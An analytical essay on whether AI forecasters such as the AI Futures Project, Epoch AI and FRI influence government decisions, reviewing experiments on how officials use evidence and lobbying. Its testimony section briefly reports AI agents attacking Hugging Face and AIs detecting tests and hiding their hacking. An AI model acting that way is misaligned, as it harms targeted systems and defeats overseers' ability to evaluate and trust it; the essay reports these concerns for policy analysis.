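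Senators have also sought out people with good forecasting records. Bernie Sanders arranged for three researchers to brief senators of both parties in private on September 16, 2026, according to The Next Web's *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* (2026). One of them, Ajeya Cotra, had come near the top of Lifland's 2025 forecasting survey. But she had also just helped investigate the Hugging Face incident, which may have interested the senators far more than her predictions.

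### Kokotajlo's Senate testimony

On September 30, 2026, Kokotajlo testified to the Senate subcommittee that covers disaster management, chaired by the Republican Josh Hawley. He guessed that there was about a 50% chance that AI companies would automate AI research by the end of 2028 (Kokotajlo, 2026, *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*). He said that AI agents already write almost all the code at these companies, which are starting to train them to do the rest of the research.

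He told the senators that people at an AI company now manage AI employees. Once research was automated, they would be more like the board of a company staffed entirely by AIs, and would depend on AI-written explanations to know what was happening. Such a company could run groups of agents hundreds of times larger than the one that attacked Hugging Face.

Kokotajlo also expects misaligned AIs to become harder to detect. AIs increasingly recognise when someone is testing them, so good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence of how they will behave elsewhere. Researchers are losing the ability to follow an AI's thinking by reading its written reasoning. And as AIs get better at hacking, they also get better at hiding what they have done.

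His first recommendation was much greater transparency, partly because METR's inquiry at OpenAI had such narrow limits. His second was to move computing power away from automating AI research. He cited estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic each use about half their compute for research and development, and suggested 10% as an example of a lower share. In his July interview with Luisa Rodriguez for the 80,000 Hours podcast, he had suggested 20%.

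Kokotajlo's earlier estimate that ten times as much compute makes AI research about three times faster gives a rough idea of the effect. A cut from 50% to 10% would leave researchers with a fifth of their present compute. If the same relationship holds at that scale, their work would slow by a factor of

3^(log₁₀ 5) = 3^0.70 ≈ 2.2.

Research would therefore go at a little under half its present speed. The slowdown could be smaller, because a company might describe some of its research as customer service or get more out of each experiment. Kokotajlo suggested that the senators check whether companies were really slowing down by measuring their progress towards automated research. METR and other groups that track AI progress could help with those measurements, even if nobody trusted their predictions.

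The hearing gave him direct access to lawmakers, but it is unclear how much his forecasts had to do with the invitation. He introduced himself as a former OpenAI forecaster and explained why he had resigned. He didn't mention *AI 2027* in his five-minute talk. Only a few sentences were predictions, and he spent more time on the Hugging Face incident and on warnings from an OpenAI researcher. The senators may have wanted to hear from a former insider, or from anyone who could explain the incident.

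According to a viewer who commented on the published talk, Hawley stressed that AI companies should be legally liable for the harm they cause. Kokotajlo answered that liability was necessary but not enough, because the race to AGI is so lucrative and penalties come so late. If a later bill limited the share of compute that companies could spend on research, it would be reasonable to look for Kokotajlo's influence, since the idea is unusual. A bill on liability would more likely reflect what Hawley already thought.

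### Epoch AI and the EU threshold

Governments' use of Epoch AI's work is better documented. The British government cited it in a discussion paper for the 2023 AI Safety Summit, and the Dutch government cited it in its policy on generative AI. The European Commission refers to Epoch in its published answers to questions about the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. A forecaster who searched policy documents in 2025, with help from a language model, found only these three references. The search missed at least some later ones, such as the Federal Reserve note published that October.

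The most important possible case is the AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵ calculations. For a sense of scale, imagine 10,000 chips that each perform 4 × 10¹⁴ calculations a second. Together they perform 4 × 10¹⁸, so they would reach the threshold in

10²⁵ / (4 × 10¹⁸) = 2.5 million seconds,

or about 29 days. The provider of a model above the threshold has to evaluate it, reduce the risks and report serious incidents, unless it can persuade the Commission that the model poses no systemic risk. The Commission can also change the threshold without a new law.

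Epoch AI may have helped set that number. In 2023, while European legislators were negotiating the Act, Epoch advised the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house scientific service. The Act's drafters could have obtained Epoch's public estimates of training compute directly or through colleagues.

However, the Commission wrote its answers to explain a threshold that legislators had already chosen. The answers show that officials found Epoch's work useful afterwards, but not that anyone used it to choose the number. The Act gives no source for 10²⁵. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 used 10²⁶, which is ten times higher, although both governments could read the same public estimates. Each government also had to decide how many companies it wanted to regulate.

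So far, the evidence consists of contact with the Commission and a later citation. It would be much stronger if a working paper from 2023 compared possible thresholds using Epoch's data. Even then, officials might have reached the same round number without Epoch's data, by making their own estimates or asking the companies. Epoch's figures might therefore have saved them time without changing the law.

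### FRI's influence on a funder and on companies

FRI's best public example of a decision that can be traced to its forecasting work is one made by a funder. In its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, FRI asked experts and superforecasters about threats to humanity and had them try to persuade one another. They predicted that AI would soon reach top scores on most existing benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing models. They also found that progress on these tests would do little to settle their disagreement about how much AI would change the world.

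Coefficient Giving later invited researchers to apply for funding to build better benchmarks. It publicly cited the tournament in the announcement, and Rosenberg says FRI "were told" that the forecasts had played a part in the idea. That claim is second-hand and comes from FRI, which benefits from it. Coefficient Giving also already had a close relationship with FRI, having commissioned research from it.

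The example still shows how a forecast can change a decision without persuading anyone that AI is dangerous. If two groups disagree about AI's effects but agree that today's tests can't settle the matter, a funder has a good reason to pay for new tests, whichever group is right.

FRI's claim to have influenced AI companies would matter more if FRI could prove it. Rosenberg says FRI has worked on the risks of AI-assisted biological and cyber attacks, and on how much particular safeguards would reduce them. AI companies have to make such estimates to decide when a model needs stronger protection. Another commenter says AI companies pay FRI for forecasts to help plan their safety tests. A company that pays for a forecast probably means to use it, though it might also want an outside opinion to support a decision it has already made.

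The companies' published frameworks offer only indirect evidence. In 2025, Anthropic's framework said that staff made informal forecasts of how much a model's performance might improve between one round of tests and the next. Anthropic hoped to improve these forecasts enough to rely on them when judging risk. Google DeepMind's framework did not explicitly include forecasting, and OpenAI's mentioned it in passing. Anthropic's staff could have adopted forecasting without any help from FRI.

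One commenter doubted that influence on these frameworks would be good, because the superforecasters in FRI's tournament had thought AI very unlikely to cause human extinction, and their advice might have encouraged companies to take weaker precautions. Rosenberg replied that FRI's work for companies had mostly concerned biological and cyber risks, where superforecasters and specialists broadly agree. Outsiders can't tell whether the advice made the frameworks stricter or looser without knowing what the advice was.

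The Swift Centre's executive director similarly says that the centre has advised AI companies and is helping a British minister's team with a central part of their policy. This would count as a stated reason if an official named the policy and explained what the forecasters had changed.

### Whether accuracy matters

Forecasters compete to be accurate, but officials seem to care much less about small differences in accuracy. The Swift Centre's director, a former UK Treasury adviser, writes in *why forecasting fails decision makers* that decision-makers don't mind whether one forecaster is 2% more accurate than another. Some ministers the director worked with could not read a graph properly. If an adviser put a bare percentage in a memo for a minister, a senior official would probably send it back as too technical.

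The director thinks numbers help most in the discussion before anyone writes the memo. Colleagues who all call an event "likely" may discover that their estimates are 40 percentage points apart, and can then work out why they disagree. A grantmaker at the charity Founders Pledge, who is also a superforecaster, knew of no important institution that could usefully respond differently to forecasts of 63% and 65%. When the grantmaker investigated a forecasting project at a security think tank, almost everyone interviewed cared more about the process than the final probability.

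Early successes can establish a forecaster's reputation, although large errors can still damage it. A popular video about *AI 2027* introduces Kokotajlo as the person who in 2021 foresaw the rise of chatbots, controls on exports of AI chips and training runs that cost $100 million. This gave viewers who had never heard of the AI Futures Project a reason to take its scenario seriously before they could check any of its predictions.

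Since then, the project has moved its dates both earlier and later. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* shows how Kokotajlo's and Lifland's median dates for AGI have changed. They define AGI as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

| When they gave the estimate | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
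|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| Second half of 2022 | 2027 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025, when *AI 2027* appeared | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

Lifland's date moved much further than Kokotajlo's, mostly before the scenario came out. In 2021 he assumed that people working on AI safety were biased towards early dates, and then AI improved faster than he expected. In the seven months after publication he pushed his date back by four years, partly because the team had corrected its model and then built a new one.

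In January 2026, several newspapers reported that Kokotajlo had delayed his prediction of doom. The AI Futures Project complained that the newspapers had compared the most likely year for a milestone in the old forecast with the median year in the new one. In an invented example, a forecaster gives AGI a 20% chance of arriving in 2027, 15% in 2028, 10% in 2029 and 8% in 2030, with the rest spread thinly over later years. The most likely year is 2027, but the median is 2030, when the total passes 50%. A reporter who learned the first date one year and the second the next would think the forecast had moved back three years, even though it hadn't changed.

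Kokotajlo had moved his median, but by less than some articles implied. The project was partly to blame, because it had not made its old medians prominent. Some reporters also mistook the website's default dates, which came from Lifland's settings, for Kokotajlo's. The project then changed the default.

Three months later, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the dates again, this time bringing Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" forward from late 2029 to mid-2028. That milestone is reached when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. When the project later graded its scenario, it estimated that AI was progressing 70–90% as fast as *AI 2027* had predicted.

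*AI 2027* was less accurate about politics than about coding. In the scenario, the Chinese government brings the country's AI projects together in mid-2026, but its writers have seen no sign that this has happened. *AI 2027* also overestimated how much public concern about AI would rise in a survey. An official seeking advice on China would have relied more on the part that seems to have been wrong than on the successful predictions about coding.

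FRI's panellists have mostly been too cautious about AI's abilities, which Rosenberg says forecasters have so far tended to underestimate substantially, with some exceptions. The evidence is less clear on how quickly people adopt AI and on its effects on society. FRI can still help officials by showing how far experts' expectations lag behind the technology, but a minister who planned around the experts' median forecast could have been badly unprepared.

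This evidence does not show that accuracy determines whom policymakers listen to. Vance read *AI 2027* within weeks of its release, before anyone could know how accurate it was. The Senate invited Kokotajlo to testify eight months after newspapers reported that he had moved his forecast dates later. The Hugging Face incident happened between those reports and the invitation, and it probably did more for his credibility with senators than any change in his median forecast.

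### 2028 or 2050

In June 2026, FRI published median dates for AGI of 2050 from its experts and 2047 from its superforecasters. Those dates assume that AGI arrives this century, and they concern a different event from the one Kokotajlo forecast. A senator who looked them up after the hearing without knowing this could have thought they completely contradicted his forecast.

Kokotajlo was talking about AI that could take over research inside an AI company, whereas FRI asked about a commercial system that beats 90th-percentile professionals at every kind of desk job. A company could automate its own research long before it sold a system that could also replace lawyers, accountants and teachers. The AI Futures Project has also said its forecasts now assume that companies go as fast as they technically can, while FRI's panellists could allow for governments slowing them down.

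Kokotajlo and the panel disagree, although both forecasts could in theory be right. In January 2026 his median for AGI was December 2030, almost 20 years earlier than the panel's forecast, even though his definition requires AI to match the top human experts rather than professionals at the 90th percentile. The main difference is that Kokotajlo thinks AI will speed up its own development once it can do the research involved, while most of the panel expects slower progress towards AI that can do every desk job.

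Officials can exploit a disagreement like this to find a respectable source for a position they already hold. One who wants a new law can quote Kokotajlo, and one who would rather wait can quote FRI. A citation may therefore show only that an official was looking for support, though this would be hard to prove because officials are unlikely to admit choosing a forecast for convenience.

How much the choice matters depends on the decision. Suppose a precaution costs $1 billion and would prevent $50 billion of damage if companies automated AI research by the end of 2028, but would otherwise achieve nothing. (The costs, and the 5% below, are invented.) It is worth buying if the chance of automation is above

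$1 billion / $50 billion = 2%.

An official who believes Kokotajlo's estimate of 50% should buy the precaution, and so should one who thinks the chance is only 5%. If the precaution cost $10 billion, it would be worth buying only if the chance exceeded 20%, so the two officials would disagree. Forecasters with very different dates can therefore support the same cheap preparations, but an official has more reason to choose between their forecasts when considering an expensive measure, such as a limit on research compute.

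Rosenberg hopes that governments will eventually learn whom to trust by comparing old predictions with what happened. He cites economists, who strongly influence economic policy but may be wrong about AI. FRI is recording their forecasts now so that officials can check them later. On the most important questions, though, officials may find out too late who was right. In Lifland's 2025 survey, which asked about the year ahead, people who expected AGI before 2030 did about as well as those who expected it later, so their short-term records gave officials little help in choosing between them.

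### How strong the evidence is

| Claim | Grade | What would strengthen it |
|---|---|---|
| Vance read *AI 2027* | Contact | A decision that he attributes to it |
| Cotra's planned briefing for senators | Contact | A senator who acts on one of her forecasts |
| Kokotajlo testified to the Senate | Contact | A bill that limits research compute, or a senator who gives his testimony as a reason |
| British and Dutch officials used Epoch AI's work | Citation | A choice that depended on Epoch's figures |
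| Epoch AI's data shaped the EU threshold | Contact and a later citation | A drafting paper from 2023 that uses the data to compare thresholds |
| FRI's tournament led a funder to call for new benchmarks | Citation, with a second-hand stated reason | The funder's own account of what it would have done otherwise |
| FRI influenced companies' safety frameworks | Contact, by FRI's account | A company that confirms what it changed and why |
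| FRI advised US national security officials | Contact, by FRI's account | A named decision and an official willing to discuss it |
| The Swift Centre is advising a British minister's team | Contact, by its director's account | The published policy and the advice that preceded it |

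## Whether officials act on outside evidence

Governments' best-documented use of AI forecasts is to cite them, but a citation doesn't show what officials would have done without the forecast. For other kinds of evidence, researchers have measured the effect on officials' actions by giving the evidence to some officials, chosen at random, and comparing what they do with what the others do. Most of these experiments concern modest measures, such as reminder letters and veterans' benefits.

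### Brazilian mayors and tax letters

The clearest case of outside research changing policy comes from Brazil. *How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment run with a national association of municipalities, which held a convention for newly elected mayors in 2016. The researchers randomly chose 881 of the 1,818 mayors due to attend and invited them to a 45-minute session on collecting local taxes. An instructor described trials in which reminder letters had persuaded more people to pay, showed the mayors a template letter and gave them a short brief. Interviewers who did not know which mayors had been invited phoned the towns 15 to 24 months later and asked whether they sent reminders.

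About 32% of the towns in the uninvited group did. Attending the session raised the figure by an estimated 10.3 percentage points. Only 38% of the invited mayors came, and they were younger and better educated than those who stayed away, so a direct comparison would have been misleading. Hjort and colleagues instead compared all the invited mayors with all the uninvited ones, then scaled up the difference to allow for the low attendance. The invitation itself therefore raised adoption by about

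38% × 10.3 = 3.9 percentage points,

or four extra towns for every hundred invitations.

The estimate is imprecise, with a standard error of 5.3 points, so the data are consistent with anything from almost no effect to one of about 21 points. Two other results make a real effect more likely. The towns' tax officials, most of whom had no reason to flatter the organisers, reported about the same increase as the mayors. The session also made no difference to an unrelated policy, electronic procurement.

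It is less clear that the research itself persuaded the mayors. Hjort and colleagues acknowledge that a recommendation without the evidence might have worked as well, and that some mayors may simply have learned that such letters existed. The researchers had also chosen a cheap, easy and uncontroversial policy, and an organisation that mayors trusted hosted the session.

In a separate experiment, the researchers gave 764 municipal officials lottery tickets for a trip to the United States and let them trade tickets for the results of studies on early childhood programmes. The officials gave up tickets worth about $36 on average, which suggests that many officials want evidence when someone brings it to them. Most changed their beliefs after seeing a result, but about a quarter did not.

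### What American cities did with their own results

Getting officials to act on evidence may be harder than convincing them of it. *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption* (DellaVigna, Kim and Linos, 2023) followed 73 trials that 30 US cities had run with the Behavioural Insights Team, an organisation that tests small changes to government communications. In one trial, a city simplified its letter to people with unpaid traffic fines. Conditions for acting on the evidence were close to ideal, because city staff helped design the trials, dealt with legal and political objections beforehand, and then received results about their own residents.

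The cities adopted the new version after only 20 of the 73 trials (27%). The strength of the evidence made little difference. Cities adopted 30% of the versions that had produced a statistically significant improvement and 25% of those that appeared to have done harm. They adopted more of the versions with the largest effects, 38% in the top third compared with 17% in the bottom third, but with so few trials the difference could be due to chance.

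It mattered much more whether the city had already been sending the letter or email before the trial. Cities adopted the new wording in 14 of 21 cases (67%) when they had, but kept a message introduced by the trial in only 6 of 52 cases (12%). Staff already had a routine for sending an existing letter and only had to change the words, whereas somebody had to decide to keep sending a new one.

DellaVigna and colleagues did not assign old and new letters at random, so departments that already sent letters may have been better run. However, the gap was just as large when they compared departments in the same city. When they asked city employees what would help them adopt successful changes, many pointed to support from decision-makers in prioritising the work. The employees rated stronger evidence among the least helpful options.

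The researchers had asked academics and nudge specialists to predict the results. Their average guess for overall adoption was 32%, close to the truth, but they greatly underestimated the importance of office routine. They expected existing letters to have an advantage of only 11 percentage points, when the real figure was 55.

### How officials read a study

An official who accepts a piece of evidence can still misread it. Vivalt and Coville (2023), in *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, tested this mainly at workshops run by the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank, where 162 of 526 eligible attendees took part. Government officials, aid staff and researchers judged how likely various effects of a development programme were, then saw new results and revised their answers. Vivalt and Coville randomly varied the results and their margins of error.

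A careful reader should give an imprecise study less weight. In the standard statistical model, the weight on the new result is

old variance / (old variance + new variance),

where variance, the square of the standard error, measures uncertainty. Suppose an official expects a programme to raise school attendance by 10 points, with a standard error of 4, and a new study finds an increase of only 2 (all invented figures). If the study's standard error is also 4, it should get a weight of 16/(16 + 16) = 50%, and the official should now expect 6 points. If the study's standard error is 8, its weight should fall to 16/(16 + 64) = 20%, and the official should expect 8.4 points.

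The participants responded too little to such differences. They also changed their minds more when an effect was larger than they had expected than when it was smaller. Together, these biases could lead them to expect effects almost 10% larger than the model implied, with a range of uncertainty 31% too narrow. The researchers in the sample had much the same biases as the officials. The Brazilian officials did not respond more to larger-than-expected effects, so that bias may depend on the setting, but they too gave large studies less extra weight than their size justified.

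Officials who neglect uncertainty could find a forecast more persuasive than they should, especially if they remember only the median date. Vivalt and Coville found that people paid more attention to a study's precision when they saw its sample size instead of a confidence interval. AI forecasts have no comparable sample size, but a forecaster could tell an official how often similar predictions have been wrong.

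A more recent experiment tested what makes officials recommend a policy. In November 2025, Spohn, Lasky-Fink and Linos (2026), in *What policymakers want*, asked American local government employees to choose between pairs of invented programmes with randomly varied features. These are the differences that some of the features made to the chance of a recommendation:

| Comparison | Difference in percentage points |
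|---|---|
| Large effect rather than none | 28 |
| Favourable politics rather than unfavourable | 8.9 |
| Low cost rather than high | 5.7 |
| Fits existing processes rather than needing new ones | 5.4 |
| Study of 5,000 people rather than 20 | 3.2 |
| Randomised experiment rather than a focus group | 2.2, which could be chance |

Respondents also tended to assume that programmes with larger effects had better research behind them, even though effect size and research quality were unrelated. Nakajima (2021) found that US education officials preferred large studies from places like their own, but did not prefer experiments to observational research. *Do Policymakers Distinguish Correlation from Causation?* (2026), an international survey experiment registered in July 2026, will test whether policymakers confuse the two.

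Spohn and colleagues emailed 227,721 people and fewer than 1% replied, so the respondents may have been unusually interested in research. Only 2.5% of respondents held elected office, and nobody had to pay for the programmes they recommended. The result on wording is still useful. Respondents were at least 10 points more likely to recommend a programme with a large effect if they saw the effect as a percentage change instead of a change in percentage points. In the earlier example of AI licensing, the minister would probably be keener on the law if told that it "halves the risk" than if told that it cuts the risk by 5.5 percentage points, although both descriptions are correct.

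### Why a briefing worked when lobbying did not

Experiments with state legislators seem to give conflicting results on whether information changes their positions. In the experiment reported in *Legislating while Learning* (Zelizer 2018), a staffer for a veterans' caucus briefed 76 members of a Southern state legislature on bills about veterans. Each member heard about roughly four of the 16 bills, chosen at random. Members cosponsored 13.5% of the bills they had heard about and 8.1% of the others. Chance is an unlikely explanation for the difference, since almost every member accepted a briefing and the sample included 1,216 pairs of members and bills.

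*The Limits of Lobbying* (Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer, 2023) found no increase in support in any of four experiments in which lobbyists supplied the information.

| Experiment | Who provided the information | Sign of support | Without the information | With it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2016, Southern state | A citizen advocate, in person | Cosponsoring a bill | 16.3% | 13.5% |
| May 2016, Northern state | A college's lobbyist, by email | A tweet | 2.9% | 1.4% |
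| January 2017, Northern state | The same lobbyist, by email and post | A tweet | 3.4% | 2.4% |
| March 2018, Northern state | The president of a trade association, by email | A tweet | 0% | 0% |

The Northern experiments are weak evidence that lobbying fails. In 2016 and 2017 the lobbyist asked every legislator for a tweet but sent only some of them a page of research, so the comparison tested the effect of the research page, not of the lobbying as a whole. In 2018 no legislator in either group tweeted. Legislators may also have supported the programmes without saying so on social media.

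The Southern experiment is more useful because a caucus staffer gave the same information to another randomly chosen group. Those legislators cosponsored 26.7% of the bills they heard about, over 10 points more than the control group. But the draw had happened to give the staffer more of the bills that were already popular. After Camp and colleagues adjusted for this, the staffer's effect fell to 4.0 points, with a standard error of 3.1, and the advocate's was −1.2, with a standard error of 2.1. The gap between them is 5.2 points. Treating the two estimates as independent, its standard error is roughly

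√(3.1² + 2.1²) = 3.7 points,

so the experiment can't rule out that the advocate and the staffer were equally persuasive.

Camp and colleagues think the staffer had more credibility, and Zelizer's earlier results make this plausible. The staffer told legislators that the caucus had not endorsed any of the bills. One bill had a serious drafting error, and members briefed on it were 17 percentage points less likely to vote for it, even after its sponsor had corrected the error. A briefing that can lower support for a bill is more useful to a legislator than one that only promotes it. The citizen advocate, by contrast, was a disabled veteran who openly campaigned for veterans' causes.

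The messenger's neutrality may not fully explain the result, because the staffer was also an insider. Zelizer says in the Niskanen Center's *Policymakers follow informed expertise* that he held the meetings with about 75 legislators himself, on behalf of the caucus. The caucus gave him standing that an unknown researcher would have lacked. Like him, Epoch AI takes no position on policy, but it does not work for the legislature. The AI Futures Project is more like the advocate, because it recommends a plan. No experiment has yet compared a neutral outsider with a neutral insider giving legislators the same information.

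Timing may partly explain why these efforts failed when people usually consider lobbyists influential. All four experiments took place after legislators had largely settled the text of the bills. Camp and colleagues suggest that lobbyists may have more influence earlier, when they can help decide which problems a legislature takes up and how it drafts a bill. Forecasters mostly hope to influence that same stage.

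### Emails about AI

*Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting* (Schiff and Schiff, 2023) reports a field experiment that tested messages about AI policy on politicians. In late 2021, the researchers and an AI think tank emailed all of the roughly 7,300 state legislators in the United States. Some legislators received expert information with a fact sheet, and others received a story, such as the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams after a facial recognition error. A control group received only basic information about the think tank. The researchers recorded who clicked on the material and who registered for or attended a webinar.

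Expert information raised legislators' engagement by 28%, and stories raised it by 34%. These are relative increases, so if, hypothetically, 10 in every 100 legislators in the control group had engaged, about 13 in every 100 would have done so in each of the other groups. Messages about ethics did as well as messages about the economy. This was true regardless of party, according to an article about the experiment, *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (Schiff and Schiff, 2024).

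This result gives some support to the AI Futures Project's decision to tell a story, since legislators were at least as willing to click on a story as on a fact sheet. But the emails described a real arrest or existing competition with China, whereas *AI 2027* describes events that have not happened. The experiment also took place a year before the release of ChatGPT, when legislators heard much less about AI. Although it found a counterfactual effect on attention, clicking takes very little effort and is several steps away from changing a law.

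Legislators engaged more if their state had not yet passed any AI laws, perhaps because they had more to learn, or if their legislature was well staffed. An organisation that relies on email may therefore have most trouble reaching legislatures with few staff, which most need outside help.

Nobody appears to have run a comparable experiment with forecasts, though Eva Vivalt is planning one. Even a small trial could be informative if it recorded what officials intended to do before and after seeing a forecast, and then checked what they did.

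### Forecasts that governments asked for

Governments have also commissioned forecasts themselves. Forecasters then don't have to get officials' attention, but the officials may still not use the forecasts.

The best-known programme was a tournament run by IARPA, a research agency that serves the US intelligence agencies. From 2011, five research teams competed to answer questions about world events, such as whether a leader would lose power by a certain date. IARPA scored each forecast by the squared gap between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, so lower scores are better. If the event happened, an 80% forecast would score (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04 and a 60% forecast would score 0.16.

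The Good Judgment Project, led by the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, won IARPA's forecasting tournament so convincingly that the agency dropped the other teams after two years. The project trained volunteers, put the most accurate ones into teams and gave their forecasts extra weight. The tournament ended in 2015, when the research programme was complete. It showed how to make forecasts more accurate, but policymakers had no obligation to act on them.

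The intelligence agencies also ran a classified prediction market from 2010 to 2020, where staff with security clearances made more than 190,000 forecasts. The Good Judgment Project's best method was about 30% more accurate than this market. The pooling method may explain much of the difference, because the comparison set a sophisticated way of pooling forecasts against simple market prices. The result therefore doesn't prove that amateurs can beat analysts who see secret intelligence, although people often cite it as proof.

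Bradley Stastny and Paul Lehner found that the market's forecasts were more accurate than the agencies' written reports. David Mandel replied that it was too soon to tell, partly because readers had to guess which probabilities the reports' writers meant. The political scientists Laura Resnick Samotin, Jeffrey Friedman and Michael Horowitz later studied why the market closed, and blamed bureaucratic obstacles more than the quality of its forecasts. The market's forecasts never became a normal part of the advice that policymakers received.

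Britain started an internal forecasting platform called Cosmic Bazaar in April 2020. In its first year, about 1,300 people from 41 government departments and several allied countries made more than 10,000 forecasts. The government has published little about the forecasts' accuracy or who used them. Most of the forecasters were officials, so some could use what they learned directly in their own work, but public information shows only that they took part.

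INFER collected forecasts from public volunteers instead. The University of Maryland launched it for the US government, and it later became the RAND Forecasting Initiative, which has now closed. Officials could suggest questions about technology and security for the volunteers to answer. INFER gathered far more forecasts than Cosmic Bazaar did in its first year, but RAND's overview of the programme includes no example of a forecast changing a government decision.

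Officials may have more use for predictions about what a policy would do, and there is some evidence that people can predict this. *Forecasting Social Science* covers 100 research projects that collected predictions of their own results between 2020 and 2024. For the 66 with results, forecasters tended to expect larger effects than the researchers found, but the average forecast was still a good guide to which effects would be large. Those projects measured their results, so forecasters could learn from their mistakes, but nobody can observe what would have happened under an AI treaty that governments rejected.

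The American programmes produced many forecasts, and those from the tournament and the market were fairly accurate. But no existing routine depended on the forecasts, which was also the weakness of the new letters in the nudge trials. An agency might get more from a forecast by adding it to a report that ministers already read than by building another platform.

### How much of this applies to AI

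Most differences between a tax letter and an AI law make the AI forecaster's job harder. A useless letter wastes some postage, but a limit on how much computing power companies can use for research would impose enormous costs on them, and they would fight it. An official who hears an alarming AI forecast will soon hear from a company that disputes it. In Zelizer's experiment, by contrast, only one of the six veterans' bills that reached a vote in the House received any votes against it, and that bill had a drafting error that had provoked powerful lobbyists.

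A mayor can also usually order a letter without anyone else's agreement, whereas several offices may have to approve an AI rule. Suppose a rule needs the consent of three offices, each of which has a 32% chance of agreeing, and a good briefing raises an office's chance to 42%, about the same increase as in Brazil. If the offices decide independently, the chance that all three agree is

0.32³ = 3.3% with no briefings,

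0.42 × 0.32² = 4.3% if one office is briefed,

0.42³ = 7.4% if all three are.

A 10-point effect on one person therefore becomes a one-point effect on the rule, or four points if the forecaster reaches everyone. But the offices influence one another. If two of them follow the prime minister's, briefing that office could have the full 10-point effect on the rule. That would favour the French strategy of advising the few people in the executive who matter most.

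The samples are another reason for caution. The mayors had chosen to attend a training convention, the cities had volunteered to run trials, and Vivalt and Coville recruited people at workshops on evaluating policy. Officials who avoid such events are probably harder to persuade.

The lack of proof may hurt AI forecasters less than their critics expect. No trial can show that a treaty would prevent an AI takeover, but the American cities had proof for many improvements and still ignored them because nobody senior had made them a priority. A forecast could make AI a priority by convincing a minister that it is urgent, even if specialists still disagree about the probabilities. However, officials who pay little attention to the quality of evidence may be equally impressed by a bad forecast.

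Politicians' unfamiliarity with AI also helps forecasters, because people with weak views should change them more when they hear something new. In the earlier example, the official's own estimate had a standard error of 4, so she should have given an equally precise study a weight of 50%. If she had known less about the subject and her standard error had been 8, the right weight for the same study would have been 64/(64 + 16) = 80%. However, politicians with weak views may move just as far in the opposite direction after their next meeting, and the opportunity to influence them will shrink as they settle on positions about AI.

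If officials respond more to good news, a warning alone is less likely to influence them. The experiments did not test warnings directly, because good news in them meant a programme that worked better than expected. Still, Spohn and colleagues' respondents cared most about how much a programme would achieve, and a forecast of disaster does not give an official a policy to recommend. A conditional forecast of how much a particular rule would reduce the danger comes closer to what those respondents wanted.

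Whether officials act on outside evidence probably depends most on how much they are asked to change. The European Commission already has a compute threshold and can change it without a new law, so asking it to update an outdated threshold is like asking a city to edit a letter it already sends. The evidence from Brazil and the American cities is a reasonable guide to that kind of request, and it suggests a modest but real chance of success. Plan A would need new agencies, new inspections and the agreement of a rival government. American cities rarely kept sending a new letter even when it had worked on their own residents, so a forecaster should expect far less from a briefing on Plan A, however persuasive it is.

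## What access and connections add to argument

If officials pay little attention to the quality of evidence, they may care more about who brings it. CeSIA's co-founder thinks so, and his advice on earning officials' trust depends on it. Lobbying researchers have tried to test the idea, but many measure who gets a meeting or how much well-connected lobbyists earn, because influence is harder to observe. Only a study of what happened to the policy can show whether lobbying changed it.

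### Who gets the meeting

*Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (Kalla and Broockman, 2016) describes an experiment in which the liberal campaign group CREDO Action asked 191 members of the US House of Representatives for meetings about a bill to ban a chemical. In each district, about a dozen of the group's supporters, all of them campaign donors, had agreed to attend. In the summer of 2013, the group told 64 randomly chosen offices that the visitors were "active political donors" and told the other 127 that they were "concerned constituents".

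The label made little difference to whether the visitors got a meeting (48% of the time for donors and 43% for constituents), but it made a large difference to whom they met. Donors saw the member of Congress or the chief of staff in 8 of the 64 offices (12.5%), compared with 3 of the 127 (2.4%) for constituents. The emails never said that the visitors had given to that politician. The offices may have hoped for future donations, or thought that a group which mentioned its donors cared more about the bill.

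This experiment measures access, and it reveals almost nothing about policy. Only nine representatives cosponsored the bill during the study, in equal proportions from the two groups. Even valuable access may have a small effect on legislation. Suppose a meeting with a member or chief of staff raises the chance that the office will cosponsor a bill by 20 percentage points (an invented and probably generous figure). The donor label raised the chance of such a meeting by 10.1 points, so it would raise the chance of cosponsorship by

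10.1% × 20 = 2 percentage points,

or two extra cosponsors for every hundred offices.

Donors may not have the same advantage everywhere. In *Do political donors have greater access to government officials?*, Jenkins, Landgrave and Martinez sent public-records requests to local governments in five US states and found no evidence that the governments favoured donors. But officials are legally required to answer such requests, whereas a chief of staff can choose whom to see.

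According to *Campaign Contributions and Access to Congressional Offices*, a study of lobbying for foreign clients, legislators favour visitors who bring either electoral support or useful information about policy. American charities cannot give to campaigns, so a forecasting nonprofit has to offer information, while an AI company's executives can get a meeting by donating. Visitors who get a meeting may then have a chance to influence the drafting of a bill.

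### What clients pay for

*Revolving Door Lobbyists* (Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen, 2012) found that lobbyists who had worked for a US senator lost 24% of their revenue when that senator left office, or about $182,000 a year for a typical lobbyist. They still knew as much about the Senate as before, so the loss must come from the missing connection.

Blanes i Vidal and colleagues compared these lobbyists with others whose former employers belonged to the same party and chamber but stayed in office, to rule out changes in the party's fortunes as the cause. The revenue of lobbyists whose senator had left fell within six months and did not recover. The drop was substantial if the senator had sat on a committee that controls taxes or spending, and very small otherwise. However, the lobbyists kept about three-quarters of their revenue. Some of that probably reflects expertise, and some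 may come from friendships with people who were still in office.

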